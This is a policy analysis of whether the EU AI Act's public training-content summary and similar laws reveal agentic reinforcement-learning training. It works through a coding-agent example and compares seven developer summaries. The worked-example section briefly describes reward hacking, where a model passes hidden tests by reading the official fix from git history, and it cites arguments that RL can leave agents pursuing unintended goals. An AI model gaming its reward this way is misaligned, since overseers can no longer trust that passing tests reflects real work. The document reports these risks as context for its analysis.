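# Do Existing AI Disclosure Laws Reveal Agentic Training?

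## What agentic training is and what a disclosure could show

Agentic training is training meant to make an AI model pursue goals over many steps with tools. With enough of it, a model asked to fix a bug can open the relevant files, run programs, read the error messages and continue until the bug is fixed. The EU AI Act, California's AB 2013 and SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act require AI developers to disclose something about how they train their models, as did US federal reporting rules that the government has since rescinded. Whether such a disclosure would reveal agentic training depends on what the training consists of and what records it produces.

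### Pre-training and post-training

Developers build a large language model in two broad phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous quantity of text. Post-training is everything after that. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report on the model of that name, describes both phases. NVIDIA pre-trained the model on 25 trillion tokens of web pages, code, academic text and other material. It then ran supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples, on more than 18 million samples, followed by reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model tries tasks, a scoring system gives each attempt a score called the reward, and the training process adjusts the model towards attempts that score well.

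NVIDIA used RL in two different ways. One was RL on human preferences, in which the main model only writes chat replies and takes no other actions. People compare pairs of answers, the developer trains a second model (the reward model) to predict their choices, and the reward model then scores the main model's answers. NVIDIA's reward model takes a conversation and two candidate replies and gives each reply a helpfulness score from 1 to 5.

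The other was RL in environments. An RL environment is the software, tasks, tools and scoring rule with which a model practises. One of NVIDIA's is a mock office with five databases, 26 tools and 690 tasks, such as sending emails and scheduling meetings. After the model makes its tool calls, a program checks whether the databases are in the state a correct solution would have produced. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI labs for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. They note that practitioners tend to think of preference training and environment training as separate categories, although both are RL.

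Training in an environment is not always agentic. Most of NVIDIA's environments pose mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and similar tasks, which the model answers in a single response without using tools. *SENTINEL* (2026), a paper on training tool-using models, reserves the term "agentic RL" for training in which the model acts step by step in an environment that can execute its actions, observes the results, and earns a reward for the outcome or for the steps. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, makes a similar distinction, excluding RL that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and RL that only raises scores on static tests.

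### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants a model that repairs software. The bug below is invented, but the training method follows *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which gives the full recipe for training a coding agent.

The task opens with a report that a program for exporting spreadsheets drops the last row whenever the file does not end in a blank line. The system starts a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that holds a copy of the program's code, and gives the model three tools, one to run shell commands, one to view and edit files, and one to submit the finished work. The model writes a few lines of reasoning and makes its first tool call, to list the files. The sandbox returns the list. The model finds the export function, reads it, and writes a short script that reproduces the fault. By the twelfth call it has rewritten the loop that outputs the rows.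 It runs the tests it can see, finds that the change has broken something else, tries another repair, and submits with its thirtieth call. That length is ordinary, since most of the solved attempts that Song and colleagues collected took between 20 and 60 turns.

Hidden tests then check the result. The reward is 1 if the tests that failed because of the bug now pass and the tests that passed before still pass, and 0 otherwise. (Song and colleagues also give half credit when the model runs out of time or turns but its code works.) *CodeMidas* (2026) describes a similar set-up that keeps the tests outside the sandbox until grading, so the model can't read them. The model's text, its 30 calls and everything the tools returned make up the full record of the attempt, called a rollout.

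One rollout teaches the model very little. Song and colleagues run four on each problem and compare each one with the average of the other three. Where $R_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$ and $G$ is the number of attempts, the quantity that drives the update is

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

If the first rollout passes the tests and the other three fail, the first gets $1 - 0 = 1$ and each of the others gets $0 - \tfrac{1}{3} = -\tfrac{1}{3}$. The update then makes the model's choices in the first rollout somewhat more probable and its choices in the other three somewhat less so. It uses only the text and tool calls the model produced, not the sandbox's output. Song and colleagues use 32 problems per update, which makes 128 rollouts. The updated model then starts on the next batch.

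If all four attempts had passed, or all four had failed, every $A_i$ would be zero and the model would learn nothing from this bug. So developers look for tasks that the model solves only some of the time. Barber and Denain's interviewees said they wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. NVIDIA removed every task that its model already solved each time, and made a new curriculum once progress stalled. The choice of tasks therefore depends on what the model can do partway through its training.

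Agentic training changes, among other things, how long a model keeps working. In Song and colleagues' run, the number of turns per attempt rose gradually along with the reward. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) reports a starker case from training on general tool use. The success rate rose only from about 0.48 to about 0.55, but the average response grew from 1,000 tokens to more than 5,000 as the model learned to probe each application and chain many calls before answering.

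The reward depends only on what the tests check, so a model earns the same 1 however it passes them. Developers call exploiting this gap reward hacking. For example, a model could look up the official repair in the project's history, which is stored in a system called git and can contain that repair. Song and colleagues blocked the two git commands that would have displayed it. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality in an environment.

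### What the run leaves behind

When training ends, the developer has the environment code, the task list, the scoring rule, any rollouts it kept, and records of the computing it used. In *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026), for example, each task is a folder with an instruction file, the set-up for the sandbox, a reference solution, the test scripts that record the reward, and a configuration file that sets time and memory limits.

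Most of this material is generated during training rather than collected in advance as a dataset. Datasets such as pre-training text and the worked examples for supervised fine-tuning are fixed collections that exist before training begins, so their owners can count them, sample them and say where they came from. An environment is a program, and it yields training material only when a model acts in it. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes environments as serving the role in RL that datasets serve in earlier stages, and each of its environments includes a dataset of tasks, along with the code that runs an attempt and the functions that score it. But the tasks are a small part of the training material. In the spreadsheet example, the dataset entry is one bug report with its tests, while the model learns from the 120 or so tool calls it makes. NVIDIA's 690 office tasks,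 at the 16 attempts per task that the company uses, would give 11,040 rollouts in a single pass.

Some environments generate problems instead of drawing them from a fixed table. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) describes environments built from four pieces of code: one generates an input, one computes the right answer, one puts the problem into words for the model, and one checks the reply. The supply of problems is unlimited, so the dataset has no meaningful size.

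The origin of the material can also mislead. *CodeMidas* makes tasks from ordinary source code by cutting a core component out of a working program and telling the model to rebuild it. A developer could instead use the same program in pre-training, as text to predict. Listing "open-source code" among the training sources would be accurate in either case, so a reader couldn't tell from that entry how the developer had used the code.

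Counting environments does not help much either, because "environment" has no settled meaning. Barber and Denain found that a coding environment often holds one task, while a simulated spreadsheet application might support hundreds.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A single total for the whole model would not show how much was used for practice in environments. In agentic RL, much of the work is running the model to produce rollouts. Senghaas and colleagues do this on one set of processors and update the model on another, and Song and colleagues run their sandboxes on separate, ordinary machines. The total would also depend on which of these kinds of work were counted.

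### The imitation route

A model can also learn agentic skills without RL, by imitating transcripts of other agents at work, so a search for RL alone would miss this kind of training. Song and colleagues' starting model solved under 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. Fine-tuning on successful transcripts from two stronger models raised that to 57.8%, and RL then added 3.6 points. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, used no RL. They generated more than 200,000 synthetic transcripts, reached 54.2% on the same benchmark, and estimated that their method cost one twenty-sixth as much as RL for equal performance.

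Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained by imitation rarely gets far past its teacher, so a developer at the frontier, with no stronger model to copy, may need RL to go further. Developers who are catching up can still copy stronger models, which makes the blind spot worse for them. One founder told Barber and Denain that trailing labs rely more on supervised fine-tuning, and another doubted that anyone selling environments could say how much customers use them for RL and how much for producing transcripts. Developers can also get transcripts from a competitor's model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributes to the rival developer MiniMax a campaign of more than 13 million exchanges with Claude models. The campaign targeted agentic coding and tool use, and Anthropic caught it before MiniMax had released the model it was training.

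### What a disclosure would have to answer

Some people want this information made public because they think the gravest risks from AI come from systems that pursue goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers do not yet know how to set an agent's goals so that it avoids unwanted behaviour, and that RL can leave a model pursuing something its trainers did not intend. Anyone who shares that worry has a reason to ask which models had such training and what it rewarded. Developers may prefer not to disclose this because their choice of environments reveals what they are working on; Barber and Denain list confidentiality among the motives for building environments in-house.

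Four questions decide whether a disclosure reveals agentic training.

1. Did the developer use RL? A bare yes is weak evidence, because it covers a chatbot that the developer tuned to human preferences as well as the bug-fixing agent.
2. Did the tasks take many steps, with tools? This is what separates the spreadsheet bug from a mathematics problem with one final answer. Naming the tools, or giving the usual number of turns, would settle it.
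3. What did the training reward? For the spreadsheet bug the answer is "passing every hidden test", which also tells a careful reader what the reward left out, such as whether the repair was any good as engineering.
4. How much of it was there?

The fourth question is the hardest to answer well. By NVIDIA's own counts, about 1,700 of the roughly 350,000 RL tasks for Nemotron 3 Nano, or about half of one percent, belong to the two environments it classifies as agentic tool use. But the company sets the mix of subjects in each batch separately, so agentic tool use could make up a far larger share of the actual training. NVIDIA's (2025) white paper on the wider Nemotron 3 family describes training on everything at once, with software engineering and search in the same run as competition mathematics. Rollouts or compute, split by type of environment, would be a better measure than tasks.

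It also matters who learns the answer, and when. The public might read it on a web page, a regulator in a confidential file, or a business customer in the documents that come with a model. The answer might arrive before training, at release, or only on request, in which case it may stay in the developer's records if nobody asks. Early notice would give a regulator time to object, but environments come late in the process, and a developer that files before pre-training may not have chosen them yet. A different organisation may also choose them. Song and colleagues began with an open model that another organisation had already released, and nothing that organisation could have filed beforehand would have mentioned the bug reports Song and colleagues used.

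## The EU public summary template: do environments and rollouts count as training content?

The public never sees most of the documentation that the EU AI Act requires from model developers. But Article 53(1)(d) requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training" each model. These providers are the companies legally responsible for models that can do a wide range of tasks and that other firms can build into their own products. The summary must follow a template from the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models. Providers of open-source models must publish one too.

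The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), dated 24 July 2025, contains the template and 34 paragraphs of guidance. The duty to publish a summary has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older ones have until 2 August 2027. The AI Office gained the power to enforce it in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. So it matters whether the bug report in the spreadsheet example, the sandbox, and the 30 tool calls that led to the repair count as "content used for training".

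### What the summary is for

The duty to publish a summary of training content grew out of concerns about copyright. Warso, Gahntz and Keller (2024), in *Sufficiently detailed?*, trace it to amendments from the European Parliament, which was responding to organisations of authors and other rightsholders whose work developers were using to train generative models. Under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, a developer may mine text and data that it can lawfully access, unless the rightsholder has opted out. An author can't check either condition without knowing what the developer trained on.

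Under Recital 107, one of the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the Act, the summary should help "parties with legitimate interests, including copyright holders" to enforce their rights under EU law, for example by listing the main datasets and describing other sources in prose. It should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and take account of trade secrets.

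Warso and colleagues argued that legitimate interests extended beyond copyright holders to researchers, competitors, people at risk of discrimination, and people whose personal data a developer had used. The Commission accepted a similar list in its notice. The researchers' interest is the closest to the concern about agentic training, since the Commission hopes the summary will help them evaluate a model's limitations and "the potential risks and harms associated with the data used". But evaluating these is different from finding out what the model practised doing, and none of the Commission's other aims is closer to that.

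The European Commission says that, to protect trade secrets, it asked for specific details only where people need them to exercise a right meaningfully. It wanted to keep confidential "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models". A company that wants to keep its choice of environments secret could cite that passage in support.

### How the template works

The form is six pages long. In section 1 the provider identifies itself and the model, and ticks a band for the amount of training data of each kind (text, images, audio, video). For text the bands are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. Section 2 lists sources under six headings:

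- 2.1, publicly available datasets
- 2.2, private datasets from third parties
- 2.3, data that the provider crawled or scraped from the web
- 2.4, data from the provider's own users
- 2.5, synthetic data
- 2.6, anything else

Section 3 deals with copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content.

Providers must list the web domains they scraped most heavily, usually the top 10% by volume. They must name a public dataset only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of that kind they used. Most other sources need only a general description, and providers never have to say in what proportions they mixed their data. Open Future, where Warso and Keller work, was disappointed by these limits and doubted in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025) that the template would deliver the accountability it promises.

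The European Commission's FAQ describes the template as mandatory and as the "sole guidance" for writing a summary, so a provider unsure whether rollouts count has no other official source to consult. The FAQ does not mention reinforcement learning, environments or rollouts. The drafting record doesn't help either. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) tried to work out an ideal answer to each field and found it hard, partly because the Commission had finished the template in private and outsiders couldn't learn why it had chosen some fields and not others. They asked the AI Office for a guide to what each field should contain.

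The European Commission had said that it might revise the template, possibly before enforcement began, but its publication page offers only the July 2025 version. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended much of the AI Act in July 2026 but left Article 53 unchanged. It does include "Agentic AI" in a new list of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems, but that list has no effect on training summaries.

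### Does reinforcement learning produce training content?

Paragraph 13 of the European Commission's notice is the best evidence that environments and rollouts count as training content. The Commission states that the summary should cover all types of data from every stage of training, "from pre-training to post-training, including model alignment and fine-tuning". Reinforcement learning is post-training, so a provider cannot leave out a whole category of data just because it was used late in training.

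The same paragraph says that providers need not report inputs a model receives while it operates, such as documents a search system retrieves for a chatbot, "unless the model actively learns from this input data". The drafters were probably thinking of models that keep learning after release. But a model in an RL environment is also operating, since it reads files and acts on what it finds, and it learns from doing so.

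The Act's general definition of training data supports the same reading. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, it is data for training an AI system "through fitting its learnable parameters". The training process uses rollouts to adjust the model's parameters, so they fit this definition better than the environment's code does, although the environment looks more like something a company could list. The definition is not conclusive, because it refers to AI systems, while Article 53 uses the looser word "content". In its notice, though, the Commission uses "training data" and "training content" more or less interchangeably.

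The Commission also mentions reinforcement learning twice in the template itself. Section 2.5 gives "AI feedback through reinforcement learning" as an example of synthetic data, and section 2.6 includes "human generated data through reinforcement learning". Both phrases fit preference training best, because the new data there are judgments of the model's replies. They show that the Commission expected some data from reinforcement learning to appear in the summary, although neither suggests a model practising in a sandbox.

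The template's definition of "dataset" is a weak reason for a provider to leave out its rollouts. In section 2, the word means "a single, pre-packaged collection of data", and rollouts aren't packaged in advance. But the definition matters mainly in sections 2.1 and 2.2, where providers report datasets. The later headings cover data generally, including web crawls and user prompts, which aren't pre-packaged either.

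The size estimate in Section 1.3 gives limited support to a provider that wants to leave out rollouts. The section concerns the data as it stands "before the training of the model", when no rollouts exist yet, and it lets providers leave out "dynamic datasets". The Commission doesn't define that term, but a body of text that grows with every update would surely qualify. However, the exemption covers only the estimate of size, and the Commission would have had no reason to write it if dynamic data were not training data. The same section also requires the provider to indicate whether it continues to train the model on "new or dynamic data" after the last collection date.

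The trade-secret paragraph is an even weaker reason to say nothing about agentic training, because it explains how the Commission chose the fields and does not permit providers to leave any blank. It does suggest that the description can be short.

The provider's best argument for leaving rollouts out of the summary is the purpose of the law. The summary exists so that people can enforce their rights, and it is hard to think of anyone who holds a right over a model's own attempts to repair a program in a sealed sandbox, since no author wrote them and no user supplied them. The AI Office would therefore have little reason to pursue this omission before others.

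Recital 107 calls for a summary that is comprehensive in scope, and the Commission asks providers to fill in the form in good faith. The better reading is that a provider must mention every kind of material it trained on, including rollouts, but that one sentence is enough for material in which no one else has an interest. A lawyer could still reasonably argue that rollouts need not be mentioned.

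### The coding example, part by part

**Task prompts.** The bug report and the copy of the faulty program count as training content because they are fixed material that the developer holds before the run starts, and the model reads both. Where the developer reports them depends on their origin. A task from a public repository belongs in section 2.1, one from a private vendor in 2.2, one that the developer scraped from a code-hosting site in 2.3, and one that staff or contractors wrote in 2.6. A task built from a customer's session with the developer's coding assistant belongs in section 2.4, where the developer answers yes or no and describes the product that the data came from.

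A developer can fill in all of these entries without revealing much. If it used 10 trillion tokens of public text, it would have to name only the public datasets larger than 300 billion tokens. All of NVIDIA's roughly 350,000 RL tasks, at a generous 1,000 tokens each, would total 350 million tokens, so even a public task collection of that size would fall under the general description of smaller datasets. For a vendor's private tasks, the developer names the datasets only if they are publicly known. Otherwise it describes their modality, the nature of their content and their language, and "text and source code, mostly English" would arguably be enough.

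Two rules make tasks even harder to see. First, filtering or pre-processing a collection doesn't create a new dataset under the template. A developer that listed open-source code for pre-training, then cut pieces out of the same programs to make repair tasks in the manner of *CodeMidas*, might argue that it had nothing to add. Second, section 2.5 excludes the use of AI models to "clean or enrich" data, such as by writing text descriptions of images. An AI-written bug report attached to a real program looks similar to such a description. The Commission doesn't address whether turning code into a task is pre-processing or something new. It also doesn't address programs that generate unlimited problems and contain no collection, though section 2.6 is the natural place for them.

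The training process receives only the reward from an environment's code, the software that runs the sandbox and the hidden tests. Because the model never trains on the code itself, the code isn't training data under the definition, although it determines what the model learns. The hidden tests aren't "testing data" under the Act either. *Article 3*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines that term as data for an independent evaluation of a system before release, whereas these tests guide the training itself. Neither the Commission's notice nor its template mentions environments.

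So a developer could buy or build a thousand environments without having to disclose the environments themselves. It would have to disclose only the text that passes through them, including any file the model opens while it works, because that file becomes a tool output.

**Tool outputs from the live web.** Suppose the model, stuck on the export function, searches the web and reads a page of documentation for the spreadsheet library. The page becomes part of the rollout. The developer could say that it never trained on the page, because the update applies only to the model's own text and tool calls. That defence is weak, because the training process computes the update with the page in the model's context and adjusts the choices the model makes after reading such pages. This seems close to what the Commission meant by a model that "actively learns" from its input.

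The aims of the law also favour disclosure. The developer has copied someone's page to train a model, perhaps thousands of times over the run, and the page's owner may have opted out. Section 2.3 covers crawled data and also data that the provider has "otherwise compiled from online sources", which is broad enough to include pages fetched by a browsing tool. Web pages that a model reads in training therefore probably count. The same reasoning covers sandbox output, such as error messages and file lists, but outsiders have little interest in it.

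A reader of the summary still might not notice, because the developer lists domains by the volume of content scraped, without showing whether a page came from a bulk crawl or from a model's search. A site that the model visited only a few times would also fall outside the top 10%. The field for each crawler's purposes is the most promising. A developer that listed its browsing tool there and wrote "supplies pages during reinforcement learning" would reveal a good deal, but the Commission doesn't explain how to fill in that field.

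**Human-written scoring guides.** The hidden tests don't measure good engineering, so the developer might pay experienced programmers to write a scoring guide for each task and have a second model score each attempt against it. A guide might require, for instance, that the repair touch only the export function. Section 2.6 lists two very similar kinds of data: datasets that commissioned workers have labelled, and human-generated data through reinforcement learning. A guide shapes the model only through the score, but so do human preferences, which the Commission is very unlikely to have meant to exclude. Scoring guides therefore count, and the text covers them more clearly than anything else the developer makes for its own environments.

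The second model's scores also count, because they are "AI feedback through reinforcement learning" under section 2.5. The developer must name the scoring model if it is on the market, or describe it if it is the developer's own unreleased model. Oddly, a developer that scores a task with an AI judge must report that another model's output helped train its own, but one that scores the same task with ordinary programs as hidden tests reports nothing about its scoring. What each developer reports is the same whether the model being trained worked for 30 steps or answered in one.

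**Rollouts.** Section 2.5 appears to exclude rollouts, because its introduction limits it to training on the outputs of "another AI model" and a rollout is the model's own output. Without that limit, the section's yes-or-no question would seem to cover them, since it is about whether the provider created "synthetic AI-generated data" to train the model, which is a fair description of a rollout.

It is a strained reading of section 2.5 to apply it to a model's own attempts on the grounds that each update creates a new model. The released version did learn from attempts by hundreds of earlier versions that the developer never put on the market, and the template does require information about a provider's own unreleased models. But the Commission wanted this field to reveal distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, and to stop providers from using an intermediate model to hide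 the sources of their data. Neither concern arises when a single model improves by learning from its own attempts.

The remaining heading, section 2.6, covers any data that the earlier ones miss. All its examples involve human work or offline material, so a lawyer could argue that it covers only content from outside the training process. But its opening words have no such limit, and the Commission's stated aim for section 2 is completeness. Rollouts therefore probably count under section 2.6, and one sentence about them would satisfy the requirement. The Commission has not said how providers should treat a model's own output.

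The answer is clearer if the developer stores the rollouts. If a company saves a released model's successful attempts and uses them as worked examples for the model's successor, the transcripts come from another model in the ordinary sense. Section 2.5 clearly applies to them, even if they match word for word what the older model produced during its own training.

**Transcripts from another model.** The easiest case is fine-tuning on successful attempts by stronger models, as Song and colleagues did. Section 2.5 covers training directly on another model's outputs, "in particular through model distillation", and the developer must name any source model that is on the market and link to its summary if one exists. Disclosure also serves one of the Commission's aims, which is to help companies learn when others have used their models in this way. A developer that trained on another company's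 model outputs without permission, as Anthropic alleges MiniMax did, would have to name the model publicly or risk a fine.

A reader would learn which model generated the training data but not what the data contained, because thirty-step repairs and polite chat replies from the same model produce the same entry. Even so, the template reveals more about a developer that copies agentic skills from another model than about one that develops them by reinforcement learning with programmed tests. It therefore reveals least about agentic training at the frontier, where there is no stronger model to copy.

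### Later versions of a model

Providers must publish the summary by the day the model goes on the EU market, and they don't need to publish one for models that never do. If a provider trains the model further on new data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the data require a "materially significant" change. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, the Commission did not define how much further training triggers an update.

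The rule on new versions may reveal more. When a provider's versions of one model need separate summaries, each summary need only cover the data that went into that version, with a link to the summary of the original. (A similar rule applies to a company that modifies someone else's model so heavily that it becomes the provider.) If a developer gave a model already on the market another month of practice on software repairs and released the result under a new number, the new summary would leave out the trillions of tokens of web text used to train the original. It would cover only the tasks, any scoring guides, any pages the model read, and the rollouts.

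Disclosure depends on the developer accepting that environments and rollouts are training content. The Commission allows one summary to cover several model versions if the contents would be identical. A developer that thought its rollouts fell outside the template, and that reused code it had already listed, could conclude that nothing had changed and reuse its old summary.

### The four questions

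The template has no box for reinforcement learning, though the summary may still show whether the developer used it. A developer could answer yes under section 2.5 because it used AI feedback or distillation, and yes under section 2.6 because it used scoring guides or scanned books. The developer has to explain in prose, but "human-written examples for post-training" would probably meet that requirement as well as a sentence that mentioned reinforcement learning.

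The template does not require developers to say whether tasks took many steps or involved tools. The only likely clue is a browsing tool listed among the crawlers.

The template requires almost no disclosure about the reward. A developer that uses human-written scoring guides should disclose that they exist but need not say what they reward. If the test is a program, no field covers it. The Commission also excluded methods of selecting data "to increase the capability of the model" from section 3.2, which covers illegal content and would otherwise be the closest place to disclose them.

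The template does not show how much agentic training a model received, and would not even if every provider counted its rollouts. The provider may exclude dynamic data from the size estimate and need not disclose the mix of sources. NVIDIA pre-trained Nemotron 3 Nano on 25 trillion tokens of text, which would already put the model in the top size band, so no number of additional rollouts could change its band.

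The summary is public from the day of release, on the provider's website and wherever it distributes the model. The AI Office can check whether the provider has filled in the form correctly and demand corrections, but it will not review the training material work by work. An outsider would struggle to notice that a sentence about rollouts was missing. Each part of section 2 has an optional box for additional comments, so a developer could choose to answer all four questions on the same form.

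## What developers have published under the EU template

In seven summaries that six companies published between July and September 2026, no company used an optional box to describe agentic training. NVIDIA did name its reinforcement learning environments, but under the heading for other sources of data. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft mentioned reinforcement learning in passing, and OpenAI and MiniMax did not mention it in their answers.

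### How the summaries appeared

For months there were almost no published summaries to compare. In December 2025, four months after the duty to publish began, Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released major models without a meaningful summary. OpenAI and Google had included only very brief descriptions of the training data in their model cards, the documents that accompany a release.

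In January 2026, about six months after the template became available, Blankvoort and colleagues looked for summaries from those three companies and from Anthropic, Meta and xAI, and found none. They found four from smaller developers: Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the company Bria AI. They also counted a fifth document, for Microsoft's Phi-4, which resembled the template, though Microsoft hadn't labelled it as a summary under the Act. That month the news site Euractiv asked the large developers about the missing summaries. Google and OpenAI said they were working on understanding the requirements, and Mistral did not reply.

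Most of the large developers published their summaries as enforcement approached. The AI Accountability Lab, the research group at Trinity College Dublin to which Blankvoort and Pandit belong, has kept searching for published summaries. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 on 7 August 2026, five days after the AI Office gained its power to fine. Its running tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had 80 by early December.

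The same tracker lists 46 models that, on the Lab's preliminary analysis, need a summary and don't have one. They include OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash, and Mistral's Devstral 2. In August the Lab could find a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance have since published summaries, but the tracker still has none from Alibaba or Moonshot.

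Some of the existing summaries came late. Google put Gemini 3 Pro on the EU market in November 2025 but dated version 1 of its summary 2 July 2026.

### Seven summaries side by side

The seven summaries compared here cover models from most of the leading developers. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, MiniMax's *M3-the Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) covers M3, and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) covers Claude Opus 5. OpenAI published *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). NVIDIA wrote one summary for all its Nemotron 3 and 3.5 models. Microsoft wrote two. Its *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) covers a general reasoning model, and its *Data Summary for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash* (2026) covers a coding model built on it.

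| Summary and date (2026) | Reinforcement learning | Tools and multi-step tasks | Section 2.6, other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro family, 2 July | "Reinforcement learning data", with no detail | Not mentioned | Data from business operations and staff |
| MiniMax, M3, 22 July | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Data from MiniMax and its suppliers, reflecting professional work |
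| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5, 23 July | Prompts and preference data | Users' coding sessions | Physical texts |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3 and 3.5, 10 August | Environments for coding, long-context tasks and software engineering | Tool use, bought terminal and search tasks, agentic teacher models | The environments, plus agentic interaction data |
| Microsoft, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, 11 August | Rollouts on users' prompts; a reward model | Synthetic software-engineering tasks | Answered "No" |
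| Microsoft, MAI-Thinking-1, 12 August | Rollouts on users' prompts, scored by a reward model | Training data for tool use and "agentic task-completion" | Answered "No" |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, 2 September | Not mentioned | Users' data from Codex, its coding agent | Data from OpenAI and its vendors for many tasks |

### Did the developer use reinforcement learning?

Readers cannot tell from OpenAI's summary whether the data created for its models was used for supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In section 2.6, the company writes that it and its vendors "create data to help our models improve on a wide variety of tasks". Its one example is data that experienced professionals produced representing "real-world knowledge work". Those professionals might have written finished examples for the model to imitate, which would be supervised fine-tuning. They might instead have written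 tasks for it to attempt or guides for scoring its attempts, which would be reinforcement learning. OpenAI's description fits all three. Its entry on synthetic data lists several purposes for model-generated examples, including instruction following, reasoning and coding, but does not indicate how the training used them.

MiniMax's summary contains the words "reinforcement learning" only because the company left the Commission's instructions in the form. Several of its answers nearly match OpenAI's. For example, both companies describe the sites they crawled most as academic and patent repositories, legal and government resources, document-sharing services, community sites and "region-specific portals", in the same order, so the description reveals little about either model. MiniMax published six weeks before OpenAI's Astra summary, so if MiniMax borrowed the wording, it must have come from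 an earlier OpenAI summary.

MiniMax's answer on synthetic data names only its own models as sources, "including MiniMax-M2.7". MiniMax would have had to name Claude there if it had trained M3 on the exchanges that Anthropic accuses it of harvesting. The accusation may concern a different model, and the word "including" allows for unnamed sources, but the AI Office now has a written answer that it can check.

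Google and Anthropic do confirm that they used reinforcement learning. Google only lists "reinforcement learning data" among its post-training data, alongside instruction-tuning data and human-preference data. Anthropic is slightly more specific, saying that the text and images in its training corpus include "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning". Preference data suggests the kind of RL that tunes a chatbot. But a prompt could equally be a bug report like the one in the spreadsheet example, so Anthropic's description is accurate whether or not Claude Opus 5 was ever trained in a sandbox.

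Under section 2.6, Anthropic discloses only that part of the corpus came from "acquired physical texts". The section covers human-generated data from reinforcement learning, so the preference data might belong there too. It could belong elsewhere if the preferences came from AI models or a vendor supplied them, but Anthropic doesn't explain why it left the data out.

Microsoft gives the fullest account of a training procedure. It says that prompts from users of GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant, who had not opted out were inputs for "reinforcement learning rollouts" in the training of MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. The model wrote its own responses, and the prompts also helped to train an internal reward model. For MAI-Thinking-1, which learned from prompts to Microsoft's consumer chatbot, the company adds that the reward model scored the responses. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Code-1-Flash*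 (2026), published in June for the coding model's predecessor, has almost the same wording, so Microsoft was describing rollouts two months before it could be fined.

Microsoft is the only one of the six companies to use the word "rollout", and it does so in the section on user data. It answered "No" for both models under section 2.6, where rollouts would most naturally go. It apparently regards the prompt as the source and a rollout as something the model does with that source. This is the narrower of the two readings the template allows, so Microsoft describes only rollouts that began with a customer's prompt.

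DeepSeek's model card for V4, published in April 2026, doesn't follow the template. DeepSeek (2026) describes everything after pre-training as the construction of question-and-answer pairs, mostly by its own researchers. Read literally, that is supervised fine-tuning on single exchanges. But DeepSeek also recommends the model for "general agent tasks", which would be surprising if its post-training had used only such pairs.

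### Did the tasks take many steps, with tools?

NVIDIA comes closest to disclosing agentic training directly. Under section 2.6, it lists environments for reasoning and puzzles, "internal competitive-coding, long-context and software-engineering reinforcement-learning environments" and, later in the same sentence, "internal tool-use and agentic interaction data". NVIDIA thus treats environments as a source of data that section 2.6 covers, which the Commission has never said they are. The entry is about fifty words long, so a provider can make this disclosure in very little space.

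Under private datasets in the same summary, NVIDIA names the data vendor Mercor as a supplier of "agentic terminal-task data and agentic-search tool-use data". It also lists "Droid Harness Pivot" data without explaining it. Under synthetic data, it names eleven unreleased teacher models whose output it used for training. Their names include Terminal-Use, Search, Office-Work, General-Agentic, Conversational-Tool-Use and Agentic-Safety. NVIDIA says it trained each teacher on data from the same pool, selected and mixed to emphasise one skill.

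These clues mostly concern imitation and purchased data. A reader can be confident that Nemotron models learned to work with tools and that NVIDIA used reinforcement learning in software-engineering environments. It is reasonable to infer that the reinforcement learning involved long chains of tool calls, but NVIDIA lists the two separately. A reader would have to consult its technical reports to be certain.

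Readers have to infer more from Microsoft's coding summary. The company removed records of tool use from the Copilot logs before training, so the reinforcement learning that it describes most clearly started from ordinary conversation. But it also generated software-engineering tasks "at scale", some of them labelled "SWE Bench" after the benchmark. Microsoft says it did this to obtain "verifiable training signals", and that it used other synthetic data to prepare the model for reinforcement learning. A specialist would conclude that the model practised repairing software while tests scored the results, but a copyright lawyer, for whom the form was designed, probably would not. Most of this information comes from a question about the purpose of synthetic data that Microsoft added to the Commission's template.

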